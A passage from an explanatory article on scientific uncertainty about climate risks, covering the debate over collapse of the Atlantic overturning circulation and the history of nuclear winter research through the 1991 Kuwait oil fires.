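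But the IPCC described the storyline of 2 metres of sea level rise only as "low likelihood" and gave no numerical probability. A town replacing a sea wall that will last 30 years can probably ignore the storyline, but the owner of a coastal nuclear plant probably can't. For projects between these extremes, planners have to choose a probability themselves, although they know less about ice than the IPCC's scientists.

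The storyline is also hard to update. Morlighem and colleagues call its high rates of sea-level rise speculative, and evidence since 2021 makes a runaway collapse of cliffs at Thwaites this century look unlikely. That should lower the 2-metre figure, but how much is unclear, because part of it came from experts whose combined estimate does not separate cliff collapse from the other risks they had in mind.

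## Whether the Atlantic overturning circulation will collapse

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface of the Atlantic and returns cold water south at depths of thousands of metres. At 26 degrees north it moves about 17 million cubic metres of water a second, or 17 sverdrups (Sv). Most climate researchers expect it to weaken as the planet warms, but they disagree about how much and about whether it could pass a threshold and almost stop.

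In the Carbon Brief explainer *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?*, Keating describes what a shutdown might do. In one simulation with moderate greenhouse gas emissions, winter extremes approached −20°C in London despite global warming. Another study found that arable farming would end across much of Britain. The tropical rain belt would shift south, which could weaken the African and Asian monsoons.

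### Stommel's two boxes

The AMOC depends on water sinking in the far North Atlantic, where it is cold and salty and therefore dense. Rain and melting ice dilute this water and make it lighter, so less of it sinks. A weaker AMOC then brings less salt from the tropics, which leaves the northern water fresher still. Oceanographers call this loop the salt-advection feedback.

In 1961 the American oceanographer Henry Stommel showed that the feedback could give the circulation two stable states. His model has one box of polar water and one of equatorial water, with one pipe joining them near the surface and another at depth. The flow between them is

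q = k(αΔT − βΔS)

where ΔT is how much colder the polar box is and ΔS is how much fresher. The constants α and β convert these differences into differences in density, and k sets how strongly the flow responds. Cold polar water drives the flow, and fresh polar water opposes it.

Dijkstra, van Westen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stability of the Present-Day Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, explain that the temperature difference adjusts much faster than the salinity difference, so the model can treat it as fixed. For illustration, suppose that temperature alone would drive a flow of 30 Sv, and let s be the share of this that the freshness of the polar water cancels. Then

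q = 30 × (1 − s)

Rain and meltwater keep making the polar box fresher, while the flow mixes the boxes and evens them out. The mixing works at a rate of s times the size of the flow, whichever way the water is moving. The circulation is steady when this rate equals the supply of fresh water. With a supply of 7.2 in the same units, there are three steady states:

| s | Flow | Mixing rate | After a small disturbance |
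|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 18 Sv | 0.4 × 18 = 7.2 | Returns to 18 Sv |
| 0.6 | 12 Sv | 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 | Moves away |
| 1.2 | 6 Sv, in reverse | 1.2 × 6 = 7.2 | Returns to 6 Sv in reverse |

The middle state is unstable. If s rises from 0.6 to 0.65, the flow drops to 10.5 Sv and the mixing rate drops to 6.8, below the supply of 7.2. The polar box then gets fresher, and the flow weakens until it reverses. The other two states are stable, so the circulation can be either strong or weak with the same amount of rain.

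The strong circulation can persist only up to a supply of 7.5, at which point s is 0.5 and the flow is 15 Sv. Above that limit, the flow reverses. Cutting the supply back to 7.2 does not restore the strong circulation, because the reversed flow is also stable at that level. In this simple version, the supply would have to drop to zero. Scientists call this dependence on history hysteresis.

The real Atlantic also has winds, eddies and sea ice, which may strengthen the salt feedback or counteract it. Whether they counteract it enough to remove the second state is a structural uncertainty. Greenland ice cores record abrupt temperature changes during the last ice age, and switches between a strong and a weak AMOC probably contributed to them. But the ice-age Atlantic had huge ice sheets around it and far more sea ice, so Dijkstra and colleagues do not treat these switches as proof that today's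 circulation has two states.

### Weakening, tipping and collapse

Weakening means only that the flow decreases, and it may be reversible. The AMOC tips when it crosses a threshold beyond which its own feedbacks carry it to the weak state. The collapse is complete once it settles in that state, for which modellers commonly use an upper limit of 6 Sv. This transition could take a century or more. René van Westen of Utrecht University told Keating that a simulated AMOC might still be at 12 Sv in 2100 even though it was already collapsing. The flow could also fall below 6 Sv without tipping, if warming steadily reduced it and reversing the warming would let it recover.

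News reports often confuse projections of how much the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) will weaken with estimates of the chance that it will shut down. In climatetippingpoints.info's *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?*, the geographer David Armstrong McKay traces one example from 2026. A study had projected that the AMOC would weaken by 51% by 2100, and the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf had told reporters that he put the chance of an eventual shutdown at more than 50%. Channel 4 News then told viewers that scientists saw a more than 50% chance of a catastrophic slowdown by the end of the century, which was neither the study's finding nor Rahmstorf's estimate.

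Robert Kopp and colleagues argued in Nature Climate Change in 2024 that the phrase "tipping point" obscures more than it explains. In their view, it covers too many different natural and social processes, and it conveys urgency without helping anyone decide what to do, because the thresholds are too uncertain to serve as targets. They also argued that people confuse these thresholds with political limits such as 1.5°C of warming, which do not mark any known threshold in the climate. They would prefer scientists to describe each process in specific terms.

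This is a fair criticism of much of the public debate about the AMOC, but the phrase has an exact meaning in Stommel's model, where it refers to the point at which the strong state ceases to exist. The distinction also matters in practice, because a government that plans to overshoot a temperature target and cool the planet later needs to know whether the circulation would recover.

### Dating a collapse from temperature records

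A system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the two-box example, the speed of recovery is proportional to 1 − 2s. With a freshwater supply of 4.8, s is 0.2 and the speed is 0.6. With a supply of 7.2, s is 0.4 and the speed is 0.2. The speed falls to zero at the threshold. Weather constantly disturbs the ocean, so slower recovery makes the fluctuations larger and each year more like the one before. Statisticians can look for both changes in a long record as early-warning signals.

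Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used such signals to estimate a date. Nobody measured the AMOC continuously before 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland as a substitute. They assumed that the circulation was approaching a threshold like Stommel's under steadily increasing pressure, and calculated when it would cross it. Dijkstra and colleagues give the result as 2065, with a 95% range from 2037 to 2109.

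Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in Science Advances in 2024 that the uncertainties were too large to predict any tipping time. They applied the same method to other temperature datasets and other substitutes for the AMOC, and got dates from 2054 to 8065. The temperature south of Greenland depends on many things besides the AMOC. The method also works only for a slow approach to a threshold, so it would probably miss tipping caused by very rapid change or by a large random fluctuation.

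Niklas Boers, a co-author of the reply, had reported in 2021 that the AMOC was losing stability. He still believes it has moved closer to a possible threshold, but when Keating asked about predicting the date of a collapse, he answered, "No way. It just doesn't work." Rahmstorf also doubts that a reliable warning is possible without a century of accurate data. Both men take the risk of collapse seriously, so their doubts are strong evidence against relying on predicted dates.

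### Collapses in climate models

Another way to test for a second state is to add fresh water to the Atlantic in a full climate model. Van Westen and colleagues did this in *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (2023), which Science Advances published the following year. They increased the fresh water very slowly until the AMOC collapsed. According to Dijkstra and colleagues, it collapsed at about 0.5 Sv of added fresh water, and in the reverse experiment it did not recover until the amount fell to about 0.1 Sv. A model with realistic continents, winds and ice therefore showed the hysteresis that Stommel's model predicts.

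The amount was very large. For comparison, *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, a study from June 2026, uses 0.09 Sv in 2100 as a high-end estimate of Greenland's meltwater. But van Westen's team had left out global warming, which also makes northern water lighter. In later runs of the same model, the AMOC collapsed under realistic warming scenarios. One study from 2025 put the threshold at about 2.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures and found that a collapse could begin as early as 2063 with moderate emissions.

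In 1996 Rahmstorf linked the existence of a second state to how much fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, at about 34 degrees south, which oceanographers can measure. If it carries fresh water out, a weaker AMOC leaves more behind and the salt feedback is destabilizing. In the simulation by van Westen's team, this export peaked just before the collapse, and the team proposed the peak as an early-warning signal. The measured export is about 0.15 ± 0.09 Sv. In many climate models, the AMOC imports fresh water instead, partly because the models produce too much rain over the Indian Ocean. These models may therefore make the circulation look more stable than it is.

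The measurement is suggestive but not decisive. Wind-driven currents and sea ice also move fresh water, and their feedbacks differ between models. In van Westen's own model, two states could exist even when the AMOC was importing fresh water. A 2023 intercomparison added 0.3 Sv of fresh water to eight models. After the water was shut off, the AMOC recovered in half of them and stayed weak in the rest. The direction of the freshwater transport did not predict which would recover, but the runs were short, and this indicator is meant for slow changes.

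In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied 34 climate models. They used simulations in which carbon dioxide quadrupled instantly and stayed at that level for 150 years, as well as the intercomparison's runs with added fresh water. The AMOC weakened a lot but did not collapse, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. That water has to sink somewhere, and some still sank in the Atlantic. They concluded that a collapse this century, meaning a flow below 6 Sv, is unlikely.

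Dijkstra and colleagues write that even if a weak, shallow flow survived, the effects on society would be just as severe as those of a complete shutdown. Much of their disagreement with Baker's team is therefore about what to call a collapse, and less of it is about how much the circulation would weaken.

Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues looked beyond 2100, where most climate simulations stop because they require so much computing. In their 2025 study, deep mixing in the North Atlantic typically stopped around the middle of this century, and the AMOC shut down after 2100. Keating reports shutdowns in 67% of runs with very high emissions, 30% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. The figures on climatetippingpoints.info are 70%, 37% and 25%, and according to the site, the team inferred some of the shutdowns from the trend instead of simulating them. These percentages are shares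 of model runs, and would be probabilities for the real ocean only if the models were a fair sample of how it might behave.

The result mostly concerns the next century, so it is compatible with the Baker team's finding about this one. But crossing a threshold before 2100 could commit the circulation to a shutdown afterward, and a reassuring forecast that stops in 2100 may miss it.

The models in most of these studies leave out meltwater from Greenland, and many researchers suspected that adding it would make a collapse more likely. The June 2026 study ran one model to 2300 with and without this meltwater. The meltwater weakened the AMOC further but had little effect on how abrupt or reversible the change was. *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, published in October 2026, also reports that the circulation could recover. These results make it less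 likely that Greenland meltwater is the missing process that would tip the AMOC, though the faults in how models transport fresh water remain.

### Two observational constraints, two answers

Even if the AMOC doesn't collapse, model projections of how much it will weaken vary widely. For intermediate emissions, the average projected weakening is 32% by the end of the century, give or take 37 percentage points. Two teams tried to narrow this range using observations. One concluded that the AMOC would weaken less than the model average, and the other that it would weaken much more.

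In *Observational constraints imply limited future Atlantic meridional overturning circulation weakening*, Bonan, Thompson and colleagues (2025) estimated that the AMOC will weaken by 3 to 6 Sv, or 18 to 43%, by the end of the century, whatever the emissions. They compared 18 climate models and found that the AMOC weakens by 10 to 15 Sv in models where it is strong today, but by only 3 to 6 Sv in models where it is weak. They fitted a line to the results and read off the loss at the AMOC's actual strength. Measurements from moored instruments gave a loss of about 5 Sv. ECCO, a reconstruction that fits an ocean model to many kinds of data, has a slightly weaker AMOC and gave a loss of about 4 Sv.

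A pattern across 18 models could be a coincidence, so they looked for a physical reason. The strength of the circulation is roughly

ψ = g/(2ρ₀f₀) × Δρ × H²

where Δρ is the difference in density between northern and tropical water, H is the depth of the overturning, and the first factor is a constant that combines gravity, the density of seawater and the Earth's rotation. Because H is squared, depth matters a lot. If H shrinks from 1,000 to 800 metres and nothing else changes, a flow of 17 Sv drops to about 11. In models with a strong AMOC, the North Atlantic has less distinct layers, so warming and fresh water at the surface reach deeper and H shrinks more. The formula accounts for about three quarters of the differences in weakening between models.

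Valentin Portmann and colleagues published the opposite result in Science Advances in April 2026. They used 19 measurements of surface temperature and salinity from nine ocean regions, according to ScienceBlog. BBC Science Focus' *The US coastline is heading for an ocean disaster* reports that models tend to make the South Atlantic too fresh and the North Atlantic too cold. Correcting for both errors raised the projected weakening to 51%.

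With 19 measurements and only a few dozen models, ordinary regression easily mistakes noise for a pattern. If two measurements are nearly identical, for example, it may give one a weight of +10 and the other −9, when half each would fit almost as well. Ridge regression, the method Portmann's team preferred, discourages this by minimizing

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights

where a larger λ means a heavier penalty on large weights. The team chose ridge regression by testing four methods. For each, they left out one model, predicted its weakening from the rest, and repeated this for every model. Ridge regression had the smallest average error.

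| | Bonan and colleagues | Portmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Present strength of the AMOC | 19 surface temperatures and salinities |
| Method | Linear regression, checked against a physical formula | Ridge regression, chosen from four methods |
| Periods compared | 1981–2010 and 2071–2100 | 1850–1900 and 2091–2100 |
| Weakening, intermediate emissions | 18–43% | 43–59% |
| Weakening, low emissions | 18–43% | −6 to 45% |

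Part of the gap comes from the dates. The final period used by Portmann's team (2091–2100, according to To Vima) is centered ten years later than the one used by Bonan's team. *A pause in the weakening of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* cites projections in which the AMOC loses 13 to 17% of its present strength every 30 years, so ten more years would add about 5 percentage points. The earlier baseline probably matters less, because in the average model the AMOC strengthened slightly until the 1980s and then weakened.

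Most of the remaining gap seems to come from the choice of measurements. A model can have an AMOC of the right strength but the wrong salinity, and Bonan's method would not detect the error. Salinity is central to the feedback that could destabilize the circulation, so Portmann's team had good reason to include it. Bonan and colleagues acknowledge that the models' freshwater errors might affect the relationship their method relies on.

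Portmann's margin of 8 percentage points either way still looks too narrow. Leaving out one model at a time tests how well the method predicts other models, many of which share code and therefore mistakes. Didier Swingedouw, a co-author, admitted in EGU's *Observational constraints help narrowing down uncertainty on the future of the AMOC* that the choice of regions was partly subjective and that the team may have underestimated measurement errors. A planner would do better to consider anything from about 20 to 60% than to choose between the two studies, neither of which calculated the chance of tipping.

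The teams also disagree about how much emissions affect the weakening. Bonan's team found much the same weakening in every emissions scenario, while the central estimate from Portmann's team drops from 51% weakening to about 20% if emissions are low. If Portmann's team is right, cutting emissions could prevent much of the weakening this century.

### What the moorings can detect

Since 2004 the RAPID array, a line of instruments moored between the Bahamas and the Canary Islands, has measured the AMOC continuously. Before that, oceanographers had only occasional measurements from ships. RAPID's first results showed that the flow changes from day to day and season to season. The yearly average was 18 to 19 Sv in 2004–08 and 15 to 17 Sv in 2011–20. A 2023 review attributed the steepest part of this drop to winds and other natural changes over the North Atlantic.

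In *The AMOC is weakening*, Rahmstorf and Caesar (2026) report that the flow measured by the RAPID array is declining by 0.8 ± 0.7 Sv a decade. They also cite a study of the deep currents along the western side of the Atlantic, which found a much clearer decline of 2.6 Sv a decade at the same latitude but measured only one part of the circulation. According to research from 2020, scientists will need RAPID data until at least 2033 to separate the effect of human-caused warming from natural variation. The array can already detect a large, sustained drop in the flow, but it cannot show how close the AMOC is to a threshold.

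Researchers therefore look for older traces of the AMOC. The best known is a patch of ocean south of Greenland that has cooled over the past century while almost everywhere else has warmed. This cooling is expected if less heat is arriving from the south. Rahmstorf and Caesar combine it with changes in salinity, the position of the Gulf Stream and other indicators, and conclude that the AMOC has very likely weakened by about 2 Sv since the middle of the twentieth century. Some of these indicators are not statistically significant on their own, but Rahmstorf and Caesar argue that the combined evidence is convincing.

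Rahmstorf illustrated the argument in the journal's public review of *The AMOC is weakening*. Suppose weakening and strengthening are equally likely at first, and three independent records each indicate weakening with 75% probability. The combined probability of weakening is

0.5 × 0.75³ / (0.5 × 0.75³ + 0.5 × 0.25³) ≈ 0.96

The arithmetic is correct but assumes the records are independent. If all three shared a single source of error, they would count as one record and the probability would still be 75%. The second referee made this objection and added that the paper dismissed studies that found no decline. One of these, by Jens Terhaar and colleagues, inferred from the heat passing between air and sea that the AMOC had not declined since the 1960s. Rahmstorf and Caesar had rejected it partly because it ignored heat stored in the ocean. The referee replied that including stored heat would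 have made the AMOC appear to strengthen.

In June 2026 the editor, Sjoerd Groeskamp, discouraged the pair from submitting a revised version. He called the statistical approach compelling but agreed that the evidence was not independent. In September, *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) added to the case against a decline. The past weakening is less certain than Rahmstorf and Caesar claim, though this does not show that the AMOC has been stable.

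The argument about the AMOC's past also affects forecasts. McCarthy and Caesar (2023), in *Can we trust projections of AMOC weakening based on climate models*, found that models and observations often disagree about whether the AMOC strengthened or weakened during parts of the twentieth century. Many models are probably missing something if it did weaken, but their record is better than it looks if it did not.

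### How far the specialists agree

In its 2021 report, the IPCC judged that the AMOC would very likely weaken this century. It had "medium confidence" that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, and treated such a collapse as an unlikely outcome with severe effects, much as it treated collapsing ice cliffs.

Rahmstorf's figure of more than 50% is for a shutdown at any time, most likely after 2100, so it is compatible with the IPCC's statement. The figure is his own judgement, based partly on the long simulations by Drijfhout's team, of which he was a member.

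The 2026 review by Dijkstra and colleagues is the best evidence of what specialists on different sides can agree on. Its 22 authors include Rahmstorf, Boers, Peter Ditlevsen, and Ben-Yami, whose team had rejected the Ditlevsens' date. They also include Richard Wood of the UK Met Office, who worked on the study of Southern Ocean winds. They conclude that today's AMOC has a second, much weaker stable state, though they concede that this will be difficult to prove. They also conclude that the IPCC should reconsider its assessment, but they leave open the probability of a collapse before 2100.

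The review grew out of a workshop in Utrecht, and its first six authors work at the university there. Much of the new evidence comes from the Utrecht group's simulations with a single climate model. Other groups should repeat the slow freshwater experiment with newer models, which is possible but takes a lot of computing time.

More cautious oceanographers still expect the AMOC to weaken, and the second referee of Rahmstorf and Caesar's paper described a broad consensus on this. Swingedouw, whose team projects that the AMOC will lose half its strength, says that no current-generation model produces a full collapse before 2100. In Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'*, the oceanographer María Paz Chidichimo said that focusing too heavily on collapse may not help, because changes in the AMOC are already affecting people. Although scientists have not agreed on a probability, Iceland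 has designated a possible collapse a national security concern, its climate minister told Reuters in November 2025.

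## Nuclear winter from 1983 to the Kuwait oil fires

In 1983 five American scientists calculated that smoke from a large nuclear war could push temperatures on land far below freezing, even in summer. One of them, Richard Turco, coined the name "nuclear winter", according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*. Other researchers soon added winds, oceans and seasons to the calculation and generally found less cooling. Nobody could measure the smoke from a nuclear war, so when Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, many people treated the fires as a test of the theory.

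### How smoke could cool the ground

Two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, published the first quantitative estimate in 1982. In a series published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in May 2026, Birks traces the idea to work on supersonic airliners, ozone and wildfire smoke. Levi and Rothman (1985), in *Nuclear winter*, a review for physicists, report that the pair assumed fires across a million square kilometres of forest and suggested that burning cities and oil stores might produce even more smoke. In a passage reproduced on AZ Quotes, Crutzen and Birks expect noon sunlight at the ground to fall by at least half, and possibly to less than a hundredth of normal.

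Nuclear winter starts when bombs set cities on fire. The smoke contains black carbon, the light-absorbing part of soot, which blocks sunlight but lets most of the ground's infrared heat escape to space, the reverse of what greenhouse gases do. The smoke heats up while the ground below gets dark and cold, and crops fail in countries far from the war.

The height of the smoke matters for two reasons. Rain washes particles out of the lower atmosphere within days, but particles in the stratosphere, which begins about 13 km up at northern mid-latitudes, are above the rain and can stay for more than a year. Smoke also cools the ground more if it is above most of the greenhouse gases. In a deliberately oversimplified model by Levi and Rothman, the surface starts at 30°C. Adding a layer of smoke that absorbs all the sunlight lowers this to 9°C if the smoke is below the greenhouse gases, which still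 trap heat, and to −39°C if the smoke is above them.

The amount of smoke matters up to a point. With the Sun overhead, the share of sunlight that gets through is roughly

e^(−a × m)

where m is the mass of smoke above each square metre of ground and a is the area of light that each gram absorbs. In its 1985 review, the US National Research Council assumed 180 million tonnes of smoke, spread evenly between 30 and 70 degrees north, and set a at 2 square metres per gram. This works out at 1.6 grams of smoke above each square metre, which lets through about 4% of the light. A quarter as much smoke would let through about 45%. According to the National Academies' *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, a chapter of that review, extra smoke makes little difference once the sky is dark, but the cooling drops off rapidly below about 40 to 50 million tonnes.

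Earlier city fires and nuclear tests totalling hundreds of megatons had no noticeable effect on the climate. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, argues that this was because the tests took place over many years, mostly above deserts, atolls and wasteland, and started no fires. The city fires of the Second World War were spread over many months, so little of their smoke built up in the atmosphere.

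### The TTAPS calculation

Turco's co-authors were Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, and the group became known by its initials, TTAPS. They had previously modelled volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and dust storms on Mars. For their main case they chose a war of 5,000 megatons, with 1,000 of these aimed at cities and industry. They estimated the smoke from each kind of fire by multiplying four numbers:

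smoke = area burned × fuel burned per square metre × share of the fuel that becomes smoke × share of the smoke that rain does not remove at once

They assumed that 228,000 square kilometres of outer city districts would burn, with 15 kg of fuel per square metre. Of this fuel, 4.5% would become fine smoke, and 75% of that smoke would remain in the air after the first rain. This gives about 115 million tonnes of smoke. City centres, forests and smouldering fires brought the total to about 225 million tonnes.

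They put this smoke into a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single column of air with average conditions. The model had no winds to move the smoke and no oceans to warm the land, and they assumed the smoke covered the Northern Hemisphere at once. Temperatures on land fell by about 30°C within 20 days. In many of their simulated wars, land reached −15 to −25°C, according to the abstract of *Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983). The bombs also threw up dust, which prolonged the cooling but caused much less of it than the smoke.

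The team knew that the lack of oceans was a serious omission. It estimated that ocean heat would make the temperature drop about 30% smaller in the middle of continents and 70% smaller near coasts, so a drop of 30°C would become about 21°C inland and 9°C by the sea.

The group also simulated an attack of only 100 megatons, all on city centres, and the land cooled about as sharply as in the main case. Sagan used this result to set a "very rough threshold" for severe effects at a few hundred nuclear explosions over cities. Levi and Rothman point out that the group had changed its assumptions for this attack. It doubled the fuel in city centres and the share of each city that counted as its centre, and more than doubled the share of fuel that ended up as lasting smoke. These changes raised the amount of smoke nearly tenfold, to 135 million tonnes, or about 60% of the main case. With the original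 assumptions, the attack would have produced only about 14 million tonnes, well below the level at which the cooling drops off.

Levi and Rothman also calculate that the fires would have to cover a tenth of the built-up area of about 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people. Even without a change in the climate, the 100-megaton attack would have been among the worst massacres anyone could plan, though it was far smaller than the 5,000-megaton one.

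### Adding winds, oceans and rain

Covey, Schneider and Thompson (1984), in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, used a three-dimensional model that included winds. They kept a thick band of smoke over the northern mid-latitudes for one to three weeks. Simulated temperatures in continental interiors still fell well below freezing within days, whatever the season.

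Modellers at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, instead ran simulations in which the smoke could drift. They simulated the release of 150 million tonnes from five places in North America, Europe and the Soviet Union. In a simulated July, the ground beneath the smoke cooled by as much as 30 to 35°C, but large parts of the world were hardly affected until the smoke had spread out, which took about a month. With a tenth as much smoke, only a few places cooled, by a few degrees.

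Some of the missing physics would make the problem worse. In a simulation led by scientists at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, sunlight heated the smoke so much that part of it rose from 2–5 km to 15–25 km, above the rain. Three weeks after a war in July, ten times as much smoke remained as in a simulation without this heating. After a war in January, three times as much remained.

Two large reviews followed. The National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985) assumed a war of 6,500 megatons, which its committee considered neither the most likely case nor the worst (National Academies' *The Baseline Nuclear Exchange*). The committee used the TTAPS model to estimate that daylight would be dimmer than on a very cloudy day for about two weeks, but it said the processes were too complex for detailed quantitative prediction.

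The other review came from SCOPE, an international scientific committee on environmental problems. *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (Turco, 1986) reprints its summary. If the war came between spring and early autumn, land under dense patches of smoke could cool by 20 to 40°C within days. Average summer temperatures across the northern mid-latitudes could fall to autumn or early winter levels for weeks. After a winter war, the weather in many places would be hard to tell from an ordinary severe winter, at least at first.

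The estimates of smoke varied widely:

| Study | War (megatons) | Smoke (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | 5,000 | 225 |
| National Research Council, 1985 | 6,500 | 180 (range 20–650) |
| Levi and Rothman, 1985 | 5,000 | 4–318 |
| SCOPE, 1986 | about 6,000 | 50–150 |

Three of these ranges start close to or below the level at which cooling drops off quickly. SCOPE assumed that rain would remove 30 to 50% of the smoke within a day and called this assumption "a major uncertainty". It estimated the smoke from city fires by extrapolating from much smaller fires, because nobody had measured one so large.

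These reviews were less independent than they look. Toon and Turco were members of the National Research Council's committee, and Ackerman, Crutzen and Turco helped write the SCOPE volume. The three-dimensional simulations are better evidence because several groups built them separately, but those groups also had to assume how much smoke there would be.

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, two of the modellers who had found freezing continents in 1984, concluded that the likely result was closer to a nuclear autumn. They wrote in *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) that the original theory's apocalyptic global outcomes now had a vanishingly low probability. That same year, Turco said the theory stood on "a much firmer scientific basis than ever before". He cited new simulations, including one of Thompson's, in which land cooled by up to 35°C within a week,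 and said the temperature drops were very similar to the 1983 results when properly compared.

Both descriptions can fit the same simulations. Turco was quoting the largest temperature drops, while "autumn" suits the average over a continent or a season. Autumn temperatures in July could still destroy farmers' entire crops. Sagan had noted that a cooling of 12 to 15°C would by itself wipe out American wheat and maize. Thompson and Schneider's revision was therefore strong evidence against human extinction, but much weaker evidence against famine.

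The five TTAPS authors published a reappraisal in 1990. They now thought that rain would immediately remove at most 10 to 25% of the smoke, rather than the half that earlier studies had generally assumed, and they still expected severe cooling. By then, researchers had come to see forest fires as a secondary source of smoke. Richard Small and Brian Bush had estimated in 1985 that attacks outside cities would burn 10 to 100 times less fuel than earlier studies had assumed, and wildland smoke remained secondary even after SCOPE raised their figure about tenfold.

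Most of the mechanism survived, including the dependence on cities. SCOPE thought that near-total burning of fewer than 100 of the largest industrial urban areas could produce enough smoke. A threshold measured in megatons held up less well, because the smoke depends much more on what burns than on the size of the bombs. In 1989 Thomas Malone wrote in a letter, *Nuclear Winter*, that SCOPE had resolved the scientific issue. A reply in The Scientist's *Nuclear Winter* said the issue was far from settled, because the cooling depended on an unknown amount of smoke. Malone was right about the mechanism, but the reply was right to focus on the amount of smoke, which mattered most.

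### The public quarrel

The TTAPS group showed its results to almost 100 scientists at a closed meeting in April 1983. It announced them at a conference in Washington on 31 October and 1 November, but Science did not publish the paper until 23 December, so for seven weeks most scientists could not check the claims reported in newspapers. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account, describes how restrictions on covering the American invasion of Grenada, a few days before the conference, left reporters short of news, so they wrote about nuclear winter instead.

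A companion paper by biologists, *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (1983), stated that human extinction "cannot be excluded". Sagan, a co-author, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the superpowers should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size at the time, below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. A successful first strike might also ruin the attacker's own climate.

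Sagan began the article by saying that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than other claims. He described the model's main limitations, such as its lack of winds, and said that adding winds might reduce a 40°C drop in temperature to 30°C. But he left this correction out of the rest of the article to provide "a small margin of safety". He also left out some effects that would have made the cooling worse. Readers who wanted to know what would probably happen needed the best estimate instead.

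Edward Teller, the Livermore physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that Teller did not deny that the climate might cool, but argued that there were too many uncertainties to know. He had a point, since the National Research Council had also declined to make a detailed prediction. But the uncertainty did not make nuclear war safer, because the true amount of smoke could have been above the central estimate as easily as below it. Teller gave no reason to plan for the low end.

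Some critics had no stake in the weapons laboratories. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, quotes the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, who wrote in Nature in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity", and George Rathjens of MIT, who called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. Sagan had thanked Rathjens and Teller for discussing or reviewing a draft of his article. In the Wall Street Journal, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz 1986) used Sagan's line about higher standards of evidence against him and declared the theory dead. That verdict went well beyond the evidence, since SCOPE had just concluded that average summer temperatures could fall to autumn levels or lower.

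Ross sees a split by employer, with university scientists and civilian agencies on one side and the weapons laboratories, which gained from the arms build-up, on the other. But two of the simulations that supported severe cooling came from weapons laboratories, Livermore and Los Alamos, and Michael MacCracken of Livermore helped write the SCOPE volume. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, finds political influence on both sides of the debate, in the models' assumptions as well as in the criticisms of them.

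Historians have mostly judged the science less harshly than Seitz did. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that ordinary scientific review corrected the first estimates, while supporters of Reagan's missile defence plans used the dispute to discredit the scientists. Lawrence Badash also takes the research seriously in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), but finds that it had little effect on American policy. Paul Rubinson describes how the Reagan administration limited the theory's political effect by presenting it as support for existing policies, and Matthias Dörries traces its influence on later arguments about global warming. In *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (2023), Robock, Xia and colleagues say they believe the theory helped to end the arms race. This is hard to establish, because Soviet and American leaders had several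 other reasons to cut their arsenals.

### Smoke over Kuwait

In January 1991, as war began in the Persian Gulf, Sagan and Turco warned that burning oil wells could disrupt the climate of southern Asia. They said the effects might resemble those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, after which New England had snow in June. This forecast depended on many wells burning for a long time and on enough smoke reaching the upper atmosphere. Other scientists, including Richard Small and a British team led by Keith Browning, predicted that the smoke would stay low.

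The retreating Iraqi army set fire to about 600 wells and other oil installations in February. *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Hobbs and Radke, 1992) reports measurements from two research aircraft that flew through the smoke between 16 May and 12 June. The fires were burning about 4.6 million barrels of oil and giving off about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. Over parts of the Gulf, the smoke absorbed 75 to 80% of the sunlight. Bahrain, 400 km from the fires, had its coldest May in 35 years, about 4°C below normal.

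The effects outside the region were negligible. The aircraft never found smoke above 6 km, less than half the height at which the stratosphere begins there, even after the smoke had travelled 1,600 km. A separate British flight campaign in March also found that the smoke stayed low. Torres, Bhartia and Larko (2014) report in *Space View of the 1991 Gulf War Kuwaiti Oil Fires* that satellites sometimes detected thin smoke as far west as the North Atlantic.

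Hobbs and Radke explain that the fires were not intense enough to push smoke through the layers of warm air that often sit above the Gulf and act as a lid. Sunlight heated the smoke at a rate of about 25°C a day around noon, and some of it rose a short distance. The particles also attracted water, so clouds and rain removed them within days.

Sagan later acknowledged in his book *The Demon-Haunted World* that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and that Asia had been spared. Like the $60 trillion estimate for Arctic methane, his forecast was conditional. It depended on the smoke rising that high, so the outcome did not refute it. But Sagan still misjudged whether the smoke would rise, which was what people needed to know and what Small and Browning's team got right.

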